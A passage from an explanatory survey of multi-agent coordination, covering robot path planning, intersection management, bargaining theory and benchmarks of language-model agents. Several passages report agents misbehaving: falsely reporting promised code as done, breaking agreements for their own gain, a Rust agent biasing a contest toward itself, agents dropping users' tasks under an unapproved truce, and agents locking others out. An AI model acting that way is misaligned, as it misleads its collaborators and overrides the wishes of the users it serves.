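The guarantee does not cover the corridor with the bay, because that corridor has no loops. Suppose A and B again have to change places and B has the higher rank. B tries to move into cell 1, but A has no way out except through B. B's next-best choice is to stay in cell 2, so neither robot moves. Both ranks then rise by one, so B still outranks A, and the same thing happens in every later step. Users of PIBT therefore need to set a maximum number of steps, after which the program reports failure.

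Okumura and colleagues also do not guarantee that all robots will be at their goals at the same time, because one robot may force another to leave a goal it has already reached. This matters little in a warehouse, where robots leave for their next task after each delivery.

On an ordinary laptop, PIBT planned the paths of 1,000 robots on a map of 43,151 cells in at most five seconds, and the paths were on average less than 1.5 times as long as the optimal ones. But there is no general limit on how bad a plan can be. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out that the top-ranked robot takes the step it prefers even if this delays all the others.

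Real robots may also have to turn on the spot before driving off. A pushed robot may then still be in its cell when the next robot is due to enter, which breaks the chain of pushes. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) proposes a modified version of PIBT to address this. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) has each robot plan a short sequence of actions instead of a single one.

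### Reserving a place at an intersection

A warehouse operator can make all its robots follow the same planner, but cars have different owners, who may not want to hand over control. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) therefore let each driverless car control itself but require it to have a reservation before entering an intersection.

As a car approaches, it requests a reservation by sending its expected arrival time, speed and size to a program called the intersection manager. The manager divides the intersection into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise, it reserves all the tiles for the times the car needs them. A rejected car slows down and tries again. If a message gets lost, the car is only delayed,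 because it stays out of the intersection until it has a confirmed reservation.

A reservation is like a lock on a patch of road for a fraction of a second. A car requests all its tiles at once, so it never stops in the middle of the intersection to wait for more, which removes one of the four conditions for deadlock. In heavy traffic, the prototype still eventually came to a standstill, even though there was no circle of cars waiting for one another. Cars could not speed up inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer, which forced the next cars to slow down even more. Dresner and Stone solved the problem by letting cars accelerate as they crossed and refusing constant-speed crossings below 10 metres per second.

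Another problem was starvation, in which the car at the front of a lane sometimes failed to get a reservation because cars behind it had already reserved the tiles it needed. Those cars could not use their reservations, since the front car was in their way, but they could keep making new ones. The manager now estimates each car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After rejecting a car's request, it also rejects requests from cars farther away in the same lane until the nearer car has a reservation. The fix is only approximate, because the manager has only estimates of the cars' positions. Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no incentive to misreport their arrival time and speed.

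With these changes, the average delay at a simulated intersection with three lanes in each direction rose to only 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It stayed within a second of the lowest possible delay, which Dresner and Stone measured by letting simulated cars drive through one another.

The benefits were shared less evenly when some cars had human drivers, who could not send requests and had to follow traffic lights. Dresner and Stone tested a version for roads with few human drivers that gives only one lane a green light at a time. When 5% of drivers were human, those drivers waited much longer than the average car, and in light traffic they waited longer than they would have with ordinary traffic lights.

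The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) reports that most research on such intersections uses the first-come rule, though some systems favour the longest queue or certain vehicle types, or hold auctions. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that the first-come rule needs very little information. The rule also ignores urgency, and Dresner and Stone had to add a separate rule for emergency vehicles.

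### Why identical robots freeze

Some robots have no shared planner or traffic manager and only react to whatever is near them. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) explains why two such robots may come to a halt face to face and never move again.

Each robot first calculates the acceleration that would take it towards its goal. It then chooses the closest acceleration that satisfies a safety condition, which prevents collisions. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on. Both need to accelerate forward to reach their goals, but once they are close enough, doing so would violate the safety condition. Accelerating sideways would be safe, but it is farther from the desired acceleration than zero is, so both robots choose zero. Grover and colleagues define a robot as deadlocked if it is away from its goal and its speed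 and chosen acceleration are zero, but its desired acceleration is not.

A small random nudge can get the robots moving again, but they may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues designed a procedure that provably frees two or three robots and tested it on real ones. The difficulty of analysing a group grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

A convention can break the symmetry if all the robots follow it, as with the right-of-way rules for ships or the keep-right rule that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed. But a robot can't move to the right if there is a wall there. *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines a right-hand rule with a temporary rank.

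In Chen and colleagues' method, robots normally have equal rank and steer around each other on the same side, turning more strongly the longer they are stuck. If this fails for long enough, the stuck robot nearest its goal receives the top rank, which only one robot can hold at a time. It largely ignores the others and continues while they move aside, then returns to the normal rank once it is clear of them. Chen and colleagues warn that earlier remedies could lead to livelock, in which robots escape a deadlock and then fall back into it. They tested their method on up to eight small quadrotor drones.

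In *LIVENET*, Gouru, Lakkoju and Chandra (2024) criticise right-hand rules, reservations and auctions for disturbing the robots' paths more than necessary and for working poorly when other robots do not cooperate. They also object that many methods act only after the robots have stopped. They propose a neural network that makes a robot slow down early without changing direction, as people do at a doorway. The robots do not need to exchange messages. In simulations, the network succeeded in 30% more scenarios than methods that optimise a robot's path over a short period ahead.

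### Language models as traffic controllers

A language model can also choose which robot should go first when a group gets stuck. In *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on robots that must stay within radio range of one another, so one stuck robot can hold up the whole group. The system detects a deadlock when the robots' average speed is below a threshold while they are still far from their goals.

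The program then gives the model a description or picture of the scene, and the model picks a leader and a few points for that robot to drive through. The other robots follow for 100 steps while an ordinary controller prevents collisions. In groups of ten or more, a fixed rule chooses the leaders, and the model only supplies the points.

The simulations had 5, 25 or 50 robots. No robot reached its goal without help from a high-level planner, but this is little evidence of how often robots get stuck in practice, because every test environment led to a deadlock. It is more informative to compare the language models with a conventional route planner that chose the leader and the points in their place. Garg and colleagues report that in complex environments, the language models were faster and got more robots to their goals. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old.

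Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDR*, also had the model detect the deadlock. They used neural networks trained to steer robots, and simulated the next 16 steps. From the first four steps, the model identified robots that were standing still or wandering and grouped those close together. It then chose between two remedies. Under "leader", the robot farthest from its goal goes first and the others in its group try to stay put. Under "radiation", all the robots in the group move away from its centre. PIBT turned these instructions into collision-free moves.

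In a simulated warehouse with 64 robots, Seo and colleagues counted a run as a success if it was solved within 512 steps:

| Trained network | Success alone | Success with LLMDR |
|---|---|---|
| DHC | 1% | 83% |
| DCC | 14% | 74% |
| EPH, without its own extra strategies | 6% | 68% |

With only four robots, the networks already succeeded in 99% or 100% of runs, so there was almost nothing to gain.

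It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language model, because none of the study's three experiments replaced it with a simple program while keeping PIBT and the two remedies. The instructions told the model exactly when to use each remedy, for example "leader" if any robot in the group was more than eight cells from its goal, and an ordinary program could apply that rule. Giving the model more than four steps to examine did not help much, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that most of the stuck robots were standing still. A program could easily detect that too. In a separate test with DCC, GPT-3.5 raised the success rate from 16% to 71% and the more capable GPT-4o raised it to 74%, so the quality of the model made little difference. Seo and colleagues also say that the computation language models require limits the method's use in real time.

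In both studies, the robots follow orders and do not negotiate. The language model chooses a leader for each traffic jam separately, but ordinary software keeps the robots from colliding, so a poor choice wastes time without causing a crash.

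## How do AI agents negotiate, and do they keep their agreements?

Programs were negotiating decades before language models existed. Their designers fixed which proposals the programs could make, and could often work out in advance what agreement would result. An agent that runs on a language model can propose anything it can put into words. This lets it find deals that nobody listed beforehand, but it may also talk without reaching a deal, or agree to one thing and do another.

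### Calling for bids

Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) modelled negotiation on a call for tenders. The agent with a task to hand out acts as manager:

1. The manager announces the task, which agents are eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Agents with time to spare compare the announcements they have received and bid for the task that suits them best.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one agent, the contractor.
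4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

Agents choose which tasks to bid on and managers choose among the bidders, but a manager cannot answer a bid with a counter-offer. The method works best when the agents share a goal and have no reason to exaggerate in their bids.

*Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999) describes a system that gives agents more room to negotiate. An agent can promise to do a task, to finish it by a deadline, not to start it before a certain time, or to stay away from it during a certain period. An agent asked for a result by noon can offer three o'clock instead. Talks end when everyone accepts, when the agents find that no promise will work, or when further talk would use too many resources. An agent can also withdraw a promise,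 and Wagner and colleagues suggest a penalty for doing so.

### Conceding step by step

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Zlotkin considered agents whose owners want different things. Under their monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time. They reach an agreement if either agent is offered at least as much as it asked for. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other side. Agents can't take back concessions, and the talks fail if neither agent concedes in a round, so the talks must end if the number of possible deals is finite.

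To decide who should concede, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent works out what share of its gain it would lose by accepting the other's offer instead of getting its own:

(value of own offer − value of other's offer) ÷ value of own offer

An agent with a high figure would lose a lot by giving in, so it has more reason to risk a breakdown. The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one.

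Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents both want a test machine that is free for six hours. Each must get at least one hour, they can divide the time only into whole hours, and neither gets the machine if the talks fail. Bob's agent values each hour at 10 points. Alice's agent gets most of its value from the first hours:

| Hours for Alice / Bob | Value to Alice's agent | Value to Bob's agent | Product |
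|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 2 / 4 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 3 / 3 | 72 | 30 | 2,160 |
| 4 / 2 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 5 / 1 | 84 | 10 | 840 |

Each agent starts with the deal it likes best, and the talks run as follows:

| Round | Alice's agent proposes | Bob's agent proposes | Alice's figure | Bob's figure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 0.52 | 0.80 | Alice's agent |
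| 2 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Bob's agent |
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Alice's agent |
| 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | | | Agreement |

In round 1, Alice's agent would lose (84 − 40) ÷ 84 = 0.52 of its gain by giving in, and Bob's agent would lose (50 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.80. Alice's agent concedes because its loss would be smaller. If it offered 4 / 2, its loss would still be smaller, at 0.50 to Bob's 0.60, so it offers 3 / 3 instead. It ends up with only two hours because they already give it most of what it wants, and it would risk losing them by holding out for more.

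### Fallbacks and patience

The agents settled on the deal with the highest product in the table. Nash had arrived at the same deal by a different route in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He listed four conditions for a reasonable settlement:

- No other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- The result does not depend on the units in which each side measures value.
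- Removing a deal that the two sides would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, now called the Nash bargaining solution. He measured the gains from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the negotiation fails. Zeuthen's rule leads to the same deal because the agent with the lower figure is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product.

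In the example, both agents get nothing if they disagree. Suppose instead that Bob's agent could fall back on an older machine worth 30 points to it. The deal of two hours for Alice and four for Bob now gives Bob's agent a gain of only 10, and the product drops to 60 × 10 = 600. One hour for Alice and five for Bob gives 40 × 20 = 800, so that becomes the solution. Bob's agent gets an extra hour thanks to a machine it never uses. (This also gives an agent a reason to invent a good fallback.)

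Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) deals with the cost of delay. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide something, with no limit on the number of rounds, and their shares lose value with every round that passes. Suppose a share is worth only *a* times as much to side A after a round's delay, and *b* times as much to side B. Let *x* be the share A keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share B keeps when it proposes. A has to offer B exactly as much as B could get by refusing and proposing next, so 1 − *x* = *b* × *y*. By the same argument, 1 − *y* = *a* × *x*. Together, these give:

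*x* = (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*)

| Value A retains per round | Value B retains per round | Share A gets if it proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 53% |
| 90% | 80% | 71% |
| 80% | 90% | 36% |

The more patient side gets more, and making the first offer brings a small advantage. B accepts the first offer because waiting would not get it anything better. Alice's agent has a weaker position in a negotiation because every hour of delay leaves a security error in place, even though that urgency would put its repair first under a priority rule.

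Rubinstein's result assumes that each side knows how impatient the other is. Zeuthen's rule likewise requires each agent to know how much the other values every deal. Both assume that the agents will carry out their agreement, so neither covers what happens after it is made.

### What language models change

Language-model agents can negotiate without a list of possible deals or a table of values. They can give reasons, as Alice's agent did when it explained why its repair should go first. They can also raise issues their principals never mentioned, such as what to name a new function or who will combine the code.

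However, agents may run out of time when nothing forces them to concede. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes simulated negotiations with a strict time limit. Pairs of agents using GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of cases when they knew only the total time allowed, and in 32% when they were told the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was on the number of turns instead, the models closed at least 95% of deals, so they could evidently bargain but could not tell how much time had passed.

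The evidence on how well the models bargain is mixed. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 negotiation sessions between people at a business school, reports that the leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), however, agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about what the other side wanted but did not use them to get better deals. In one exchange, the buyer's agent offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's agent replied by offering accessories and asking for the allowance to return to $5,000. Each proposal made sense on its own, but they did not fit together. Prompting the agents to plan trades between terms like these did not clearly improve the results.

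A promise between such agents is also only text in a conversation. An agent keeps it only if it remembers the promise when it acts, knows how to carry it out and still chooses to do so, whereas a lock keeps other programs out whether or not they remember it.

### Two coding agents and one program

The best-known test of such promises is *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and both can work in one program, since Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every set of features. But the features affect the same or closely related code, and in 77% of tasks, merging their reference solutions without changes produces a conflict.

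Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt. When both have finished, git merges their changes, and a small model resolves trivial clashes such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent.

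| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The size of the loss depends on how it is calculated. Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30% in their summary, and a loss of 41% after adjusting for task difficulty. The total number of successes across the five models fell by 46%. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

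Dividing work between two programmers always adds some overhead, so some drop in performance might be unavoidable. To check this, Khatua and colleagues later gave the tasks to pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The human pairs solved nine out of ten, while the agents solved about three.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could not communicate did just as well. GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of tasks with or without messages. The messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51% otherwise. Agents used the messages mainly to agree on who would edit which lines, and often did not agree on what the code should do.

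One pair of agents had to add two options to a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, and the first agent correctly wrote that it should be off by default. The second agent later reported that it was on by default. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

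Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed, and found three causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations: an agent hears the other's plan but works as if the plan did not exist | 42% | Both agents announce their changes to the same file, and one then writes its code as if the other's would not be there |
| Broken commitments: an agent does not do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports that it is done, but the merged code does not contain it |
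| Poor communication: the agents never exchange what they need to know | 26% | One agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer |

Fifty cases are too few for precise percentages, and assigning a single cause to each partly depends on judgement. Khatua and colleagues group the causes differently in the October 2026 version. They combine expectations and commitments, and add that agents have trouble using version-control tools to coordinate.

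These failures can happen without bad faith. Both agents had instructions to avoid conflicts, and neither had anything to gain from breaking a promise. The agent that received a false report could not check it because it had no access to the other agent's copy. In successful runs, the agents made promises too specific to misunderstand. They named the exact lines each would edit, or one agent offered two complete plans and the other chose one.

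### Bargaining over wood, stone and gold

CooperBench tests cooperation more than bargaining, because neither agent has to give anything up. *When Plans Collide*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines pairs of agents whose interests may conflict. It divides joint planning into three stages: finding out what the partner needs, forming a shared plan, and carrying it out. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) report detailed results from a game of the same kind.

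Two agents buy from a common stock, such as 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn certain materials into points. The agents first send up to five messages each, then decide at the same time what to buy. If together they ask for more of any material than is in stock, neither gets any points in that round. A game has four rounds, and each agent is told to maximise its own points.

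In one scenario, the first agent can earn 9 points for every 3 stone, and the second can earn 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood. Either could make 27 points alone, but there is not enough stone for both. In the best joint plan, one agent uses 9 stone to earn 27 points and the other earns 2 points from a poor project that uses gold, for a total of 29. If they split the stone evenly, they can make at most 22. The fair way to reach 29 is to take turns getting the stone.

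Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, so the failures do not come from an inability to find the best plan. They ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. When two copies of the same model played each other, talking helped a great deal:

| Conflict between the agents' goals | Share of the best joint score, without and with talk | Rounds in which supplies sufficed, without and with talk |
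|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18% → 63% | 22% → 70% |
| Moderate | 29% → 75% | 33% → 81% |
| None | 57% → 87% | 62% → 91% |

This differs from CooperBench, where messages made no difference to success. One likely reason is that an agreement in this game consists of a few quantities, which are much easier to state in full than a software design.

Still, the pairs fell short at every stage. In the first, agents volunteered information about their projects in only 56% of rounds. In the second, some settled too early. When an agent proposed quantities for both sides, it usually did so in its first message, before it knew what the other needed. Pairs also stuck with poor plans. In 29% of the rounds where they had stayed within supplies but could have done better, they repeated the same purchases. The higher score passed from one agent to the other in only 16% of consecutive rounds, and it alternated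 through all four rounds in just 2% of games. (When goals do not conflict, there is no need to alternate.)

In the third stage, agents abandoned agreements in 17% of all rounds, and in 42% of the rounds where the pair asked for too much. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and it agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Some agents proposed a division and then worked out a new one from scratch, apparently without recalling their own proposal. Others had their plan accepted and then switched to purchases that would earn them more. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate confusion from deliberate betrayal. Agents do have a motive for betrayal, since breaking a promise carries no penalty unless the pair runs out of materials or the partner retaliates.

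In 120 further games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, both agents could see each other's projects from the start. They exceeded supplies less often, in 8% of rounds instead of 12%, but found the best plan no more often than before. The rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

### Do stronger models do better?

Newer models have since surpassed those in these two studies. Mediratta and colleagues, who found in tests with Claude Opus 4.8 that messages helped much less than a fixed order, also tried stricter forms of communication. In one version, agents had to announce each change and agree on it with the other agent before continuing. The best variant succeeded in 32% of contradictory tasks, twice the rate of unaware agents, but it used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent with both requests. When each agent instead received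 the other's request word for word, with an instruction to solve both, the pair succeeded in 56% of tasks, almost as often as the single agent. This suggests that pairs do worse than a single agent mostly because they fail to find out or pass on information.

Mediratta and colleagues found that these agents often tried to keep their promises and still failed. Some agreed on a sound design but used different variable names or quotation marks, so git could not merge their work. In other cases, both agents avoided the disputed code, so neither wrote it. These failures differ from the forgotten promises in the earlier studies, and better memory would not fix them.

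Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares model generations. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured the fraction of the agents' pull requests, or proposed changes, that made it into the shared program, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

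| Versions of Claude | Proposed changes merged | Code shared between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often collided |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively much |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, many of which they abandoned after a conflict. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts by dividing up the files, which works only when the parts don't depend much on each other. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared code and got it merged. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality, however, since all the games the agents built were bad, with baffling controls and speeds at which people couldn't play. Assigning roles or putting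 one agent in charge made little difference.

Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so they could not all succeed. None knew about the others at first. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would win. The agent working in Rust pushed for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and it won. The other two kept the agreement and gave up the work their users had asked for, though no user had approved the agreement.

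### Putting agreements in writing

If agents forget or misread what they agreed to, a written record might help. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that Khatua and colleagues favour contract-like agreements between agents and new ways to check that agents have honoured them.

CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, tested GPT-5.5 on about 650 tasks in May 2026. Pairs of agents that shared their code through git completed 51% of them, and a single agent completed 56%. Teams with a lead agent, a written task list and a shared notepad completed 61%. In a smaller test, teams with all three features solved 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the notepad. All these teams had a lead, so the lead alone does not explain the gain. Having a lead also added time, because it had to combine the two agents' work after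 the other agent had finished. The set-up differs from the one in January, so it is unclear how much of the progress since then is due to the stronger model.

A written agreement can still go unread. In the system of Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, agents cannot send each other free-form messages, and the software that runs them enforces parts of their agreements:

1. An agent records the names of the functions it will provide, what information they need and what they return.
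2. The software creates placeholders for these functions, so that other agents can write code that uses them before they exist.
3. When the first agent submits its code, the software compares it with the record and rejects it if they clearly differ. The agent must then change either the code or the record.
4. If the record changes, agents that rely on it cannot finish until they have read the new version.

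Agents can also record what they discover about the code, and the software shows these notes to other agents when they open the relevant part. Xue and colleagues tested the system with five models on three sets of tasks in which agents build a program from a description. Programs built with the system passed 52% of hidden tests on average, compared with 47% for a single agent and about 41% for teams that exchanged free-form messages. With Opus 4.6 on one set, the software found a departure from the record in 54% of tasks, so many agents evidently broke written agreements too, at least at first.

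The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the enforced agreements alone contributed. The check does not run the code, so a function with the right name can pass even if it does the wrong thing. With Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, the advantage over a single agent nearly disappeared. Teams scored 70% against the single agent's 71% on one set of tasks, and 68% against 65% on another. Across all models, the system used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

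*Claim Plane* (2026) describes software that decides, before an agent writes anything, whether two agents' planned changes may proceed in parallel. Reliability improved in a test with 30 pairs of tasks.

However, not every kind of record helps. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work one after the other and let some of them see the history of earlier edits. Seeing the history raised the share of hand-offs in which the later agent overwrote the earlier one's work from 15% to 30%. Agents without the history sometimes treated the earlier code as part of the program and built on it. Those that could see another agent had made the changes often compared them with their own request, judged them to be mistakes, and replaced them.

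## Which approach leaves agents stuck?

Agents that misunderstand each other may produce work that fails its tests, but stuck agents produce nothing. Ordinary programs can avoid deadlock by requesting shared resources in a fixed order. Language-model agents might not need such a rule if they can see a deadlock coming or negotiate their way around it. Researchers have tested this with the dining philosophers problem, a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

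### The dining philosophers

Five philosophers sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher can pick up only one fork at a time but needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts both back after the meal. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a fork that a neighbour holds.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that no program can solve the dining philosophers puzzle without random choices if the philosophers all follow the same program, start in the same state, have no central controller and do not communicate directly. Suppose each philosopher takes one small step in turn, round after round. Because they started alike and follow the same program, they are alike again at the end of every round. If one were eating at that point, all five would be, which would take ten forks when there are only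 five, so nobody ever eats. The philosophers may wait forever with one fork each, or they may keep picking up forks and putting them down again, which is livelock.

Something has to make the philosophers act differently. Lehmann and Rabin let each hungry philosopher toss a coin:

1. The coin decides whether to start with the left or the right fork.
2. The philosopher waits until that fork is free and picks it up.
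3. If the other fork is free too, the philosopher picks it up and eats.
4. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again.

Somebody eventually eats with probability 1, even if an opponent who can see all past tosses decides whose turn it is. According to *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a program that analyses random processes, later work showed that the chance that somebody eats within 13 units of time is at least one in eight if no hungry philosopher ever waits more than one unit for a turn. A particular philosopher may still starve. Lehmann and Rabin prevented this with a second version, in which philosophers who have just eaten let hungry neighbours go first. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that both versions can fail when the forks don't connect the philosophers in a ring.

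An uneven start can also keep agents from getting stuck, without coin flips. In *Preserving Asymmetry by Symmetric Processes and Distributed Fair Conflict Resolution* (Chandy and Misra, 1983), every fork is either clean or dirty. At first all forks are dirty, and at least one philosopher has two forks while another has none. Hungry philosophers ask their neighbours for the forks they lack. A neighbour who is not eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over, but may keep a clean one until after their next meal. Eating makes forks dirty, so whoever has just eaten gives way next. Every hungry philosopher eventually eats, and nobody has a permanent rank.

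Lehmann and Rabin excluded direct communication, so their proof does not rule out a solution by negotiation. But identical agents that make no random choices would also send identical messages. Language models, however, usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the philosophers. The prompt explained how deadlock arises and asked the players to avoid it, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. At each step, a player could take the left or right fork, release its forks or wait. It saw only its own state and the two forks beside it. The five players moved either all at once (simultaneous play) or one at a time, after seeing the results of earlier moves (sequential play).

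GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 played 20 episodes under each condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and a program that moved at random played 30. Each episode lasted at most 30 steps.

| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock, simultaneous with messages | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% | 60% |
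| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 87% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0.303 | – | 0% |

The models recognized the risk of deadlock but often chose the same way to avoid it. In one game with three philosophers, a GPT-5.2 player wrote, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first." The other two reasoned the same way, and all three ended up with one fork each. A consistent order prevents deadlock if all the philosophers follow the same ranking of the forks, as in operating systems. But "right fork first" gives each philosopher a different first fork, so all three can pick one up and then wait for a fork that another holds.

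When messaging was allowed, each player could send its neighbours one short note per step. The notes arrived a step late, after the sender had already moved. GPT-5.2 players did what they had announced in only 29% of cases, and they deadlocked more often than without messaging.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all in simultaneous play with five philosophers:

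| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| Prompt without any goals | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.272 |
| One message per step | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before each move | 20 | 5% | 0.532 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% | 0.585 |
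| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Left-right rule | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |

Three rounds of talk prevented deadlock as well as a rule did, but each player needed four calls to the model for every move instead of one.

It is unclear whether the number of rounds made the difference. In the test with one message, players learned of each other's plans only after moving, while in the tests with three and five rounds they talked before moving. Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test a single round of talk before the move, which might have been enough.

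The left-right rule produced the most meals, exactly 22 in every episode. Philosophers with even numbers had to pick up their right fork before their left, and those with odd numbers had to do the reverse. A deadlock requires everyone to hold a fork on the same side, which can't happen under this rule. However, the group shared its meals less evenly than the groups that talked for three rounds, scoring 0.41 against their 0.69 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. One likely reason is that the software gave a contested fork to the philosopher with the lower number.

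### How far to trust the numbers

DPBench ends an episode as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, although any of them could still release it in the next step, so some of these groups might have recovered. In a true deadlock, such as one between two programs under two-phase locking, neither program can release its locks without breaking the rules. The study also defines deadlock inconsistently, and some of its wording includes episodes that merely run out of time. This inconsistency matters most for the high deadlock rates of Claude and Grok in sequential play, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute to waiting by default.

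The meal rates overstate the performance of groups that get stuck, because an episode ends at the deadlock and the rates leave out the remaining steps. A group that eats quickly and then deadlocks can have a higher rate than one that eats steadily to the end.

Random play led to deadlock less often than any of the models did, although four deadlocks in 30 episodes may not differ meaningfully from GPT-5.2's five in 20. A random player sometimes waits or drops a fork for no reason, much like a philosopher who tosses coins. This suggests that the models deadlocked more because they acted alike than because they reasoned poorly.

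Deadlock rates also depend heavily on the number of philosophers. With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%, because more philosophers had to make the same choice for a deadlock to occur. With three philosophers, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes.

The instructions in the last three rows of the table differ in how much of the solution they contain. The instruction to predict the neighbours also advised waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. The left-right rule told the players what to do, so it tested whether Gemini could follow a correct rule, not whether it could find one. All these remedies were tried on one small model, which is now old, so the contrast between one and three rounds of talk may not hold for other models.

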